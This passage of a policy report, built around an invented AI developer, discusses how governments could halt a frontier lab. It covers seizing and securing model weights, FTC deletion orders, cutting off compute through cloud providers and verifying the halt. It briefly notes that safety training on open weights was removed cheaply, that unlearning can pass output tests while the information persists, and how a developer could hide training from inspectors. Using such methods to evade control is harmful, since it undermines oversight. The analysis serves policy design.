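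Designating Anthropic or OpenAI would help officials see more clearly who depends on them and require the companies to warn regulators and customers during a major incident. But the regulators would oversee only how reliably a supplier serves British financial firms, so a developer whose model never went offline could satisfy them even if the model helped people make weapons. Designation might also make a developer harder to stop, because the government would have formally declared that the country relied on it.

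The more useful duties fall on customers. British financial firms must already decide how much disruption each important service can bear and show that they can stay within that limit. Shelby would have them rank their uses of AI by importance and ease of replacement, and prepare an explicit fallback. Under such a duty, the 20 essential customers of Larkfield, the invented developer, would have had to look for a substitute for its model L4 before any shutdown.

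### Too big to halt

The more people depend on a developer, the less believable a threat to close it becomes. Suppose an official wants to minimise total harm. Let *p* be the chance that leaving a model online causes a disaster, *H* the cost of that disaster and *D* the cost of switching the model off. The official should act when

*p* × *H* > *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/*H*.

Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion. When L4 is new, switching it off costs $2 billion, so the official should act if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. Two years later, L4 runs inside hospitals and payment systems, and switching it off costs $100 billion. The official should now act only if the chance is above 10%, although L4 is no safer than before. If customers had tested fallbacks that cut the cost to $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 1%.

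In practice, officials are likely to wait even longer, because everyone would see the disruption and know who ordered it, while the danger would be an estimate that the developer disputed.

Something similar has happened in banking. In December 2012 HSBC admitted serious failures in its money-laundering controls, which had let Mexican drug cartels move hundreds of millions of dollars through its American bank. It paid $1.9 billion, and prosecutors deferred the criminal charges and eventually dropped them. A conviction would have given regulators grounds to seize the American bank. In 2016 a congressional staff report found that senior officials, fearing for the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to pursue the case.

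A developer has reasons to encourage the fear that its failure would do wide damage. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* argues that OpenAI gains more from the impression that it would be bailed out than from an actual bailout, because that impression reassures investors and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw their support. In 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop". The White House said there would be no bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, retreated from the suggestion.

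Leicht doubts that the government would rescue an AI developer, because developers employ few people compared with the carmakers it saved in 2009, other companies could take over their chips and data centres, and the industry is unpopular. These are good reasons to let investors lose their money, but a hospital that relied on the developer's software would still be without it. A government also has to spend money on a bailout and defend the decision, whereas a developer can become too big to halt just because officials keep putting off the order.

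Regulators can keep the threat credible by choosing penalties that customers barely notice, such as a cap on training similar to the cap on Wells Fargo's assets. Shutdown drills also help by giving officials a better estimate of *D*.

### Who should pay for a closure?

Larkfield's shutdown plan set aside $500 million for the 90 days after a shutdown. If that money did not exist, or creditors claimed it first, the public would have to pay or go without protection. There are four main ways to raise it, and they don't all cover the same costs.

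| Method | Who pays, and when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Closure trust | The developer, in advance | Guards, key staff and moving customers |
| Industry fund | All developers, through regular charges based on risk | The same costs, if a developer's own money runs out |
| Shared residual liability | The other developers, after a catastrophe | Damages that the company at fault cannot pay |
| Conversion to a public utility | The industry, through levies | Acquiring a failed developer and running it for the public |

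Closure trusts have the best record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the owners of American nuclear power plants to show that they will have the money to dismantle them, and most do so by building up trust funds outside their own control. Coal mining shows why the company must not control the money. American regulators let financially strong coal companies simply promise to restore the land they mined. Peabody Energy had made more than $1 billion of such promises when it filed for Chapter 11 in 2016, and state officials had to bargain over them during its bankruptcy. Larkfield needs the regulator's consent to spend its $500 million, but if the account is in Larkfield's name, creditors could argue that the money belongs to the bankruptcy estate, so a separate trust would be safer.

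An industry fund could help if a trust proved too small. A 0.5% charge on Anthropic's revenue, annualized from the third quarter of 2026, would raise about $340 million a year. The FDIC can set each bank's charge according to risk because it has data from thousands of bank failures. Nobody has comparable data on AI developers, and with perhaps half a dozen contributors, one large failure could empty the fund. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, favors compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual that the developers own together. Developers could also use the mutual to share the cost of safety research that none of them would fund alone.

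Under Friedman's shared residual liability, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other developers would cover the rest. A formula based on measures such as compute and AI revenue would set each one's share. This is meant to give competitors a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. Suppose a catastrophe costs $400 billion and the company at fault can pay $100 billion. Three others with risk scores of 5, 3 and 2 would owe $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion. The largest bill is more than all the cash Anthropic had in October, so the scheme could bankrupt careful companies along with the reckless one. American nuclear operators share liability in a similar way, but the law caps each one's share at roughly $160 million per reactor per accident. A cap for AI developers would prevent a chain of failures but leave some victims unpaid.

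Friedman would normally make the company at fault spend all its own money first, so that it could not gamble at its competitors' expense. But he suggests exceptions for a developer whose survival would help everyone, for example because it was close to a major safety breakthrough, and any developer in trouble would have reason to claim that it qualified.

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, from the think tank New Consensus, proposes the most radical option. It would automatically convert a failed AI company of national importance into a public utility, to prevent its sale to foreign adversaries or domestic monopolists. Shareholders would lose their investment, executives would have to return some of their pay, and the price would reflect only tangible infrastructure and proven intellectual property. This would protect customers much better than an auction, but it would work less well for a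 developer that failed because its best model was unsafe. The utility could keep serving Larkfield's older model, but it would also own the dangerous one and, like a conservator, might want the revenue from it.

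## What to do with the model weights

A receiver who closes a developer must decide what happens to its model weights. A bank's receiver has an easier job, because a bank that sells a loan no longer has it. Weights are an ordinary computer file, so anyone who can read them can copy them. The copy works as well as the original, and copying leaves no mark on the original.

### How big the files are and where they sit

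The size of a model's weight file depends on how many weights the model has and how precisely the developer stores each one. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish these numbers for their best models, but some Chinese developers do. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them in half a byte each, so the model takes up about 600 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

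Suppose that L4, the main model of the invented developer Larkfield, has two trillion weights at one byte each, making a two-terabyte file. A thief inside a data centre with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. The file's size helps the defenders a little. If Larkfield capped the data leaving any one machine at a megabyte per second, which is plenty for sending text to customers, the same theft would take 23 days. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

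Files saved during training are much larger than the finished weights. Training software keeps two running averages for each weight, which it uses to adjust that weight, and it often stores the weight and both averages at four bytes each. If L5, Larkfield's unreleased model, is the same size as L4, each saved version takes up 24 terabytes. All 31 versions would still fit on seven large data-centre drives. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a study of how to remove data from language models, points out that two models with identical weights but different averages will learn differently from then on. An official who might have to restart a training run therefore needs to keep these files as well as the finished weights.

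Larkfield's register lists 54 stored copies, but it would not include many others. Each group of chips that serves customers loads its own copy into memory, so L4 may be running as thousands of copies at once. Those copies disappear when the power goes off, but the servers often keep another on a local disk so they can restart quickly. Engineers also make compressed versions, and cloud companies that resell a model run it in their own data centres.

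### Preserve, return, sell or destroy

Storing the weights securely is the sensible first step in almost every case, because the official can still choose any of the other options later. It also keeps evidence, as the preservation duty in the AI Kill Switch Act would. If Anthropic had deleted its two models during the June shutdown, it would have had to retrain them to bring them back. But someone has to guard the weights for as long as they exist, and a later government could decide to use them.

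Encryption makes both problems smaller. Once the official has encrypted the weights and wiped every unencrypted copy, the only thing left to protect is a key of 32 bytes. A method called secret sharing can divide that key among several people. To split a key *K* among five custodians so that any three can recover it, a computer picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* + *bx*²

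using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. The custodians receive *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3), *f*(4) and *f*(5). Any three of these values determine the curve and so reveal *K*, while two reveal nothing about it. The custodians might be the court, the receiver, the safety regulator, a national laboratory and a trustee for the owners. The regulator and the laboratory could not then open the file by themselves, even if the White House told them to. But the protection ends when three custodians do open it, so they should do that only on a machine with no outside connection.

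If a receiver hands a repaired company back to its owners, it can return the weights too, under conditions, because the company's staff know the model best and its customers would get their service back. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), from the agency's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, shows what such conditions could look like. It banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. After that, Rite Aid could use such a system only if it tested it before use and at least once a year, and had to stop if it lacked "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results were likely to be accurate. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as it should for a model that has already caused trouble. However, conditions work only if they are well monitored, and a developer that defied one order may defy another.

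Selling the weights raises money for creditors and keeps a useful model in service, but the buyer can't be sure of getting the only copy, and the public faces a risk from one more company. Licensing is safer if the official keeps the weights on a controlled server and sells only access. Sales abroad are a particular concern. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the export control list, as Rozenshtein recounts, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule. To stop a foreign sale, an official would probably need a letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June.

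Destroying the weights is the only option that could permanently end the risk of theft and the temptation to use the model, and the only one that cannot be reversed. It achieves less if the developer keeps its training code, data and staff, because it could then build a similar model for the price of the compute. A deletion order against Larkfield would need to cover all saved versions of L5 and any smaller models trained on its answers, and would need to come with a limit on new training.

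The official could combine these choices by keeping one encrypted copy of each model in each of two places, wiping the rest of Larkfield's 54 stored copies, and setting a date for a judge to decide whether to destroy what remains. This would preserve the evidence and the chance of reversal, and leave far fewer files to guard.

### What an inspector can prove

An inspector can confirm that a particular copy is gone by watching engineers overwrite or shred the drive. If the file was always encrypted, destroying every copy of the key has the same effect. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, can show beforehand that the file on the drive is L5.

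Proving that no other copy exists is harder. A search for the fingerprint would find only exact duplicates, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint but barely affects the model. Inspectors also can't account for weights as they do for nuclear material, by comparing the uranium a country has produced with the uranium it still holds, because copying weights uses up nothing. Logs help if a system outside the developer's control keeps them, but they can't record copies made on a machine that wasn't logged.

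Random searches are better at finding forgotten copies than deliberately hidden ones. Suppose Larkfield has 2,000 storage servers and an inspector thoroughly searches 200 of them, chosen at random. If *k* servers hold a forgotten copy, the chance of finding at least one is roughly 1 − 0.9^*k*. That is 88% for 20 copies, 41% for five and 10% for one. The search has no chance of finding a copy kept in an engineer's home.

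Technical research on "unlearning" (removing the effect of particular data from a trained model) has run into the same limits. The method in *Unlearning at Scale* keeps a detailed record of how it rebuilt a model without certain data, but the paper states that this record does not establish that the data are gone from backups, caches or saved training files. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Such a proof could show that Larkfield had removed data from the model it presented, but not that it had no older version elsewhere.

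Unlearning matters here because a developer may offer to remove a dangerous ability instead of giving up the model. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) warns against judging such a repair by the model's answers. For models trained in the usual way, an edit can pass every test of the outputs while the information stays in the model's earlier layers. The paper's experiments were on image classifiers, not language models, so it is better evidence for the reasoning than for how often this would happen with a chatbot. Still, an official who returned L5 based only on its answers would be taking a risk.

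### The FTC's deletion orders

The only real precedent for ordering a company to destroy a model comes from the FTC. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement because it takes away what a company gained by breaking the law. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the case of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data.

| Case | What the company had to delete | Deadline | Proof required |
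|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models built even partly on biometric data from its photo app's users | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Models built on data collected illegally from children | 90 days | Sworn statement |
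| Rite Aid, 2024 | Customers' images from its facial recognition system, and models derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement; written confirmation sought from outside recipients |

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica probably destroyed very little. The company was already in bankruptcy and did not contest the case. But the order bound the company's successors, and it postponed deletion for as long as a government agency needed the material.

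Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete the resulting models, but let it keep anything it needed as evidence if it explained why under oath and deleted the material afterwards. The FTC could also demand records and interview willing staff. A year later the company, renamed Paravision, covered the deletion in one sentence of its compliance report, which said it had submitted the required statements on time. The company could evidently still build good models. The same report describes a business selling facial recognition to companies and governments, trained on other images and ranked among the best in the world.

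WW and Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children, also paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Justice Department. The Rite Aid order went further than the others because it required the chain to identify outsiders who had received the images or models, tell them to delete the material, and forward their replies to the FTC. Government bodies were exempt, so a similar order against an AI developer would not cover any copy held by an intelligence agency.

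Rite Aid is the closest of the four to a safety case. The FTC's complaint was mainly that the system had flagged innocent people as shoplifters, while the other three cases were about how the companies had obtained their data. Rite Aid was in Chapter 11 at the time, and the order stated that the automatic stay did not apply to the FTC's action. That supports the view that a regulator could still enforce a deletion order against a bankrupt developer.

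None of the four orders required an outside inspector to check that the models were gone. The FTC relied on the threat of prosecution for perjury, which may be enough for a photo app but is a weak safeguard for model weights that a foreign government would pay a great deal for. Three of the companies settled and Cambridge Analytica did not oppose its order, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to destroy a valuable model.

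The FTC has since become less inclined to use the remedy. Its order against General Motors, made final in January 2026, requires the deletion of drivers' data but not of models. It defines deleted information as information that "cannot be retrieved in the normal course of business", so data may count as deleted even if a thief could recover it. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai to train facial recognition. The settlement did not require either company to delete a model. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said on the same day that people viewed deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available.

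Clarifai then deleted the material anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted three million photos, and later told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company had received the photos twelve years earlier. It did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

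### A promise never to delete

By contrast, Anthropic publicly committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions the value of old models to users and researchers, and possible risks to safety and to the models' own welfare. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

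A voluntary promise to keep model weights would not protect Anthropic from a lawful deletion order. The FTC's orders make exceptions for legal duties to keep material, and a company's own policy is not a legal duty. Because of the promise, though, an official closing Anthropic would find a complete archive of its past models. That would make the models easier to preserve, but would add to the work of deleting them.

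Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the company's promise to preserve model weights covers only its own lifetime, so the promise would lapse if the company were wound down. He suggests arranging for others to take over the weights in that case. A sealed archive, with the keys split among several holders, would largely meet this concern and would comply with an order banning all use of the model. It would not comply with an order to destroy the weights, so a court considering such an order would have to decide whether the danger of keeping them outweighed the reasons for doing so.

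### Keeping thieves out

Officials most fear theft by foreign governments. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked the Trump administration how the United States could stop China and other adversaries from stealing weights, according to Insurance Journal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, is the usual benchmark for security. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five levels of protection.

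| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

A seized frontier model would be a high-priority target, so it would need level 5. No government body has publicly shown that it meets that level for model weights, and agencies with far more experience keeping secrets have lost comparable files. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Criminals and states soon reused one of them, including in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A CIA employee also passed many of that agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks.

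A national laboratory is a better candidate to hold the weights than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was not set up to guard models from spies. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, has classified networks and armed guards. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer there.

An official who takes custody of the weights can protect them more easily than the developer could, because nobody needs to use the model. Most of the ways to steal weights exist because researchers, customers and software constantly need access to them. The official can keep the weights on an encrypted drive in a vault, with no network connection and the key split among five people. The risk of theft is greatest in the first hours, while staff, some of them angry, are collecting copies from several data centres.

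### When the weights are already public

Taking custody of a developer's weights serves no purpose once the developer has published them. Moonshot AI put Kimi K2.5 on Hugging Face in January 2026 under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it. If regulators discovered that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, they could order Moonshot to stop hosting it, and American officials could ask or order Hugging Face to take down the page. Neither step would affect the copies people had already downloaded. Some of those copies have been used to build other products. In March 2026 the American software company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5.

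Commerce could not easily repeat its June order in such a case, even legally, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can obtain freely. Safeguards inside the model would not help much either. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 for less than $200.

Nobody can withdraw released weights, so a regulator has to act before publication. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European privacy guidelines, reaches the same conclusion about personal data that attackers might extract from a model. The assessment has to rely on evidence gathered before release and allow for attacks that are foreseeable but don't yet work. The paper applies this even to weights shared with a single known partner. For dangerous abilities, that would mean testing a model with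 its safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them within days of its release.

An order can still stop the developer from publishing a stronger successor, which may help considerably because open models become outdated quickly. Officials can also warn the likely victims and give them time to prepare. Beyond that, their best remaining means of control is the hardware, because a model of this size needs a server full of expensive chips to run at a useful speed, and thousands of them to serve a large public.

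## Cutting off computing power

A developer's weights may fit on a portable drive, but the machines that train and run its models fill buildings. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. If each chip needs 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site could hold around 450,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, too many to move in a few days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt to the most dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues think governments could verify the halt because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work needs thousands of them.

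An official dealing with one defiant company also has the advantage that most of the chips belong to someone else. The managers of Larkfield, the invented developer, might risk contempt of court to keep their unreleased model L5 running, but a cloud company with thousands of other customers has much less reason to take that risk. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud providers should have legal duties to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules.

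### From the order to the halt

Suppose Larkfield has ignored an order to stop using L5 and to stop training anything stronger. It lists nine sites where it rents chips from three cloud companies. Officials first need to check that the list is complete, since a defiant developer has good reason to leave a site out. They can compare it with the providers' bills and the buildings' electricity use. Scher and colleagues would add chip makers' sales records, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The hardest chips to find are those Larkfield rents through a subsidiary or a middleman, so the order should cover affiliates and go to every large provider, including those that think they have no business with Larkfield.

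The three known providers should receive the order at the same moment, or Larkfield could move work from the first to the last. They would then act in sequence:

1. Block large transfers of data out of Larkfield's accounts and refuse it any new machines.
2. Cancel the accounts that L5's internal agents use.
3. Give training runs a fixed time, perhaps an hour, to save their work, then stop the machines.
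4. Reduce or stop customer services, if the order covers them.

The second and third steps require the provider to tell Larkfield's activities apart. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in sync and constantly exchange results over the data centre's internal network, with little outside traffic. Serving customers uses small groups of chips, and the traffic rises and falls with the working day. But much modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the good ones. Producing those answers looks much like serving customers, and so does running 20,000 internal agents.

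Requiring developers in advance to keep training, internal use and customer services in separate accounts would solve most of this, because an order could then name the accounts to stop. An order could also reduce a developer's computing power instead of cutting it off. The AI Kill Switch Act lists giving a model less compute among its milder measures.

### What a provider can see

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, which showed, among other things, how much storage the Israeli military was using in the Netherlands, but not what it was storing there.

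A computing provider knows how many chips an AI developer uses, for how long, how much data enters and leaves, and who pays. It normally does not know which model is running, what people ask the model, or whether the model has a dangerous ability. Recent Nvidia chips can also keep data encrypted while processing it, so even the provider's engineers cannot read it.

Orders to cloud providers should be written in terms of chips, hours and accounts, because a provider can enforce a limit of 10,000 chips on any one job but not a ban on training a model to design viruses.

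### Confirming that the work has stopped

A site's electricity use is the hardest evidence to fake. Suppose Larkfield runs a one-gigawatt site at full capacity, with 60% of the chips training models and 40% serving customers, and that an idle chip and its cooling use 15% of their normal power. When training stops, the site's demand should fall from 1,000 megawatts to about 490.

Now suppose Larkfield secretly keeps 5% of the site's chips, or 22,500, training. Demand would be about 530 megawatts instead, a difference that could easily be smaller than the variation in customers' use between afternoon and night. If Blackwell chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, 22,500 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in ARI's proposal and the FRONTIER Act, in about 51 days.

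One meter for the whole site is therefore not enough. A meter on each hall would make the cheating obvious, because a halted training hall should show no activity at any hour. Network records help too, since chips that train together must exchange data. The provider's usage records are a third check. If the electricity company keeps the meter records, different parties hold the three sets of records, so Larkfield would need accomplices to falsify them all.

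### Legal routes in December 2026

Cloud providers already have some power to act without a government order. Amazon's standard terms let it suspend a customer whose use threatens the security of others. In January 2021 it stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice, and a federal judge refused to make it resume. However, such terms allow suspension without requiring it, and the largest developers negotiate their own contracts, mostly in private. Congress could require every contract for large-scale training to both allow and oblige the provider to suspend service on an official order.

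Courts can also give orders to third parties. An American injunction binds anyone who knowingly acts "in active concert" with the company it names, which might include a provider that keeps renting out chips for forbidden training. In 1977 the Supreme Court let a judge order New York Telephone to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from a suspect's phones. Courts can use these powers only to support an existing case, and no federal statute yet provides for a safety order against an AI developer. The FRONTIER Act would provide for one and would bind anyone who knowingly helps to evade it.

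A recent export rule comes closer to the power an official would need to cut off a developer's compute. BIS (2026) issued it in November to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because the rule controls how the chips are used, it avoids the question, raised by the June order, of whether remote use of a model is an export. It puts the duty on the data centre, as a compute cut-off would, but it does not apply to an American developer such as Larkfield.

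Rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities are less developed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. In January 2024 the department proposed identity checks that would have covered only foreign customers, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

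### Tracking where chips are

By 4 December 2026, Congress was close to passing a chip-location law. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act would require exporters to track advanced AI chips sent abroad or keep a verified inventory of them, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

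The tracking could use inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The signal method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a nearby server. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond and must travel both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them.

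Nvidia has since begun to do something similar. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is less than a quarter of what a one-gigawatt site could hold. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip meant for Singapore is in China, but not to tell apart neighbouring data centres in northern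 Virginia.

Location tracking would do little against Larkfield, whose chips are in known buildings in the United States. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the act that a House committee passed in March covered only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. That version also gave the department up to a year to act and made inspections optional and only "periodic". Rehman, who is not a lawyer, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or companies will move the evidence first. Inspectors checking a training halt would need surprise visits for the same reason.

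### What a day of idle capacity costs

The cost of a halt depends mainly on the chips' rental price, which varies with their age and the length of the contract. The table uses three illustrative rental prices for a one-gigawatt site with 450,000 chips.

| Rent per chip per hour | One idle day | 18 idle days, as long as the June shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $21.6 million | $389 million |
| $3 | $32.4 million | $583 million |
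| $4 | $43.2 million | $778 million |

The middle row is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 agreement to pay Oracle a reported $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or roughly $37 million a day per gigawatt. A developer that owned its site would lose somewhat less. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. Spreading the cost of those products over five years and the rest over fifteen gives about $23 million a day per gigawatt, before interest.

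At $3 an hour, a day of idle chips would cost Larkfield about $32 million, or about 60% more than the Kill Switch Act's maximum daily fine of $20 million. More importantly, a fined developer can keep working. If Larkfield defied an order and kept its site running, the fine would raise the site's daily cost to about $52 million, and Larkfield would still gain if the forbidden work earned more than $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A developer whose forbidden work earned more than the fine might well pay it, but it could not keep working once the provider had switched off the machines.

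The order should say who pays for the idle chips. The developer should normally keep paying, since its defiance caused the halt, and should get a refund if a court finds the order unlawful. If the order instead excused Larkfield from paying rent, the provider or landlord would lose $32 million a day and have a strong reason to resist. Some landlords could not afford that for long. TeraWulf, a data centre company, for example, planned to borrow $5 billion by selling bonds to build a 401-megawatt site for Anthropic in Kentucky, according to the site that published Faisal's article.

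### Developers that own their machines

Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so there is no outside provider that officials could order to cut it off. They could ask the electricity company to cut the power, but this is a crude method. Large sites have backup generators, and Elon Musk's company xAI ran its first big data centre, in Memphis, partly on gas turbines installed there.

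Suddenly cutting power to data centres could also endanger the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup supplies almost at once. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to intervene to control the voltage. In Google's case, the electricity company would be more useful for checking compliance than for cutting power, because its meters would show whether Google had obeyed an order to stop.

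### Providers that are investors, rivals or hosts to others

Amazon, Google and Microsoft both invest in Anthropic and compete with it, so they would lose money as investors by enforcing an order against it but could gain as competitors. Amazon already played a part in one shutdown, since its researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June order. Nobody has shown that Amazon acted out of rivalry, but any provider that chose when and how far to cut off a competitor would face the same suspicion.

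To leave the provider no choice, the order should list which accounts to cut off and when, protect a provider that complies from being sued, and penalise one that cuts off too little or too much. Usage records also need protection, because a rival that saw them would learn how large the developer's next model is and when it will be ready. *Governing Through the Cloud* names confidentiality as a critical difficulty in giving providers a larger role. An outside auditor could receive the records and tell officials only whether the halt was working.

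Other customers may share the building. If officials cut the power to a hall that also ran a hospital's records system, they would hurt people with no connection to Larkfield. Suspending Larkfield's accounts avoids this, but it would miss any copies of L4 that cloud companies resell through their own accounts, so the order would have to cover those too.

### Models small enough to run elsewhere

Cutting off computing power works much better against large-scale work than against small-scale use. L4's weights take up two terabytes, which would fit on two servers with eight Blackwell chips each. At $3 per chip per hour, an employee who had taken a copy could run it for about $48 an hour, under another company's name if necessary. No provider would notice a customer that small. But two servers could not serve L4's 40 million individual users or run 20,000 agents.

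Training is easier to stop, but the amount of compute needed to train a capable model keeps falling. At the same 40% efficiency, 10²⁶ operations in a month would take about 39,000 Blackwell chips, which any provider would notice. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of that amount. They note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took only about four times their limit. About 400 chips could reach that limit in a month, for less than $900,000 in rent. Better algorithms and data let developers build stronger models with the same compute, so a limit that contains Larkfield this year may be too loose next year.

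## Developers that operate in many countries

A government can enforce orders only against companies, people and machines within its jurisdiction. Large AI developers have customers almost everywhere, staff in several countries and, increasingly, data centres abroad. Bank regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of their current arrangements stem from two bank failures.

### BCCI

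The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) opened in 1972 and by 1991 had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries. A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, while the managers worked mostly in London. Until the late 1980s each bank had its own auditor, so hardly anyone outside BCCI saw the whole group. According to Herring, in *BCCI & Barings*, BCCI appears to have falsified its accounts from the start. Luxembourg was formally responsible for supervising the group but lacked the staff, and had little reason to do so because BCCI did no banking there. It urged the Bank of England to take over supervision, but the Bank refused.

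In late June 1991 the accountants Price Waterhouse gave the Bank of England a draft report describing massive fraud at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). The Bank of England conferred with several other supervisors, and on 5 July officials in Luxembourg, London, the Cayman Islands, New York and California moved against BCCI. Luxembourg's regulator asked the other countries where BCCI's Luxembourg bank had branches to do the same, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992). Financial markets barely reacted, partly because most large institutions had already stopped dealing with BCCI. But the closure came in the middle of the London working day, and some banks that had paid BCCI one currency in a foreign exchange trade never received the other.

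Cooperation over BCCI became harder once there were assets to share out. American law treats a foreign bank's local branch as a separate company, so US officials collect everything the bank owns in the country, pay the branch's own creditors first and pass on only what is left. France and Hong Kong took the same approach, but Britain and Luxembourg treated BCCI as one bank whose creditors everywhere should share equally. Creditors of the American offices were well protected because US regulators had required those offices to hold $120 in assets for every $100 they owed to outsiders. Creditors elsewhere could expect less than ten cents on the dollar.

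The liquidators in England, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands found BCCI's affairs too tangled to tell which bank owned what. They agreed to pool the assets of both banks and negotiated a payment from the majority shareholders, the ruler and government of Abu Dhabi, which Gulf News put at up to $2.2 billion. The deal raised the expected return to between 30 and 40 cents on the dollar, but it needed approval from courts in all three places. The English court approved it in June 1992, and The Independent reported that the Court of Appeal dismissed a challenge by some creditors. The Luxembourg court approved it in October after holding a vote of creditors, and several creditors appealed on Christmas Eve.

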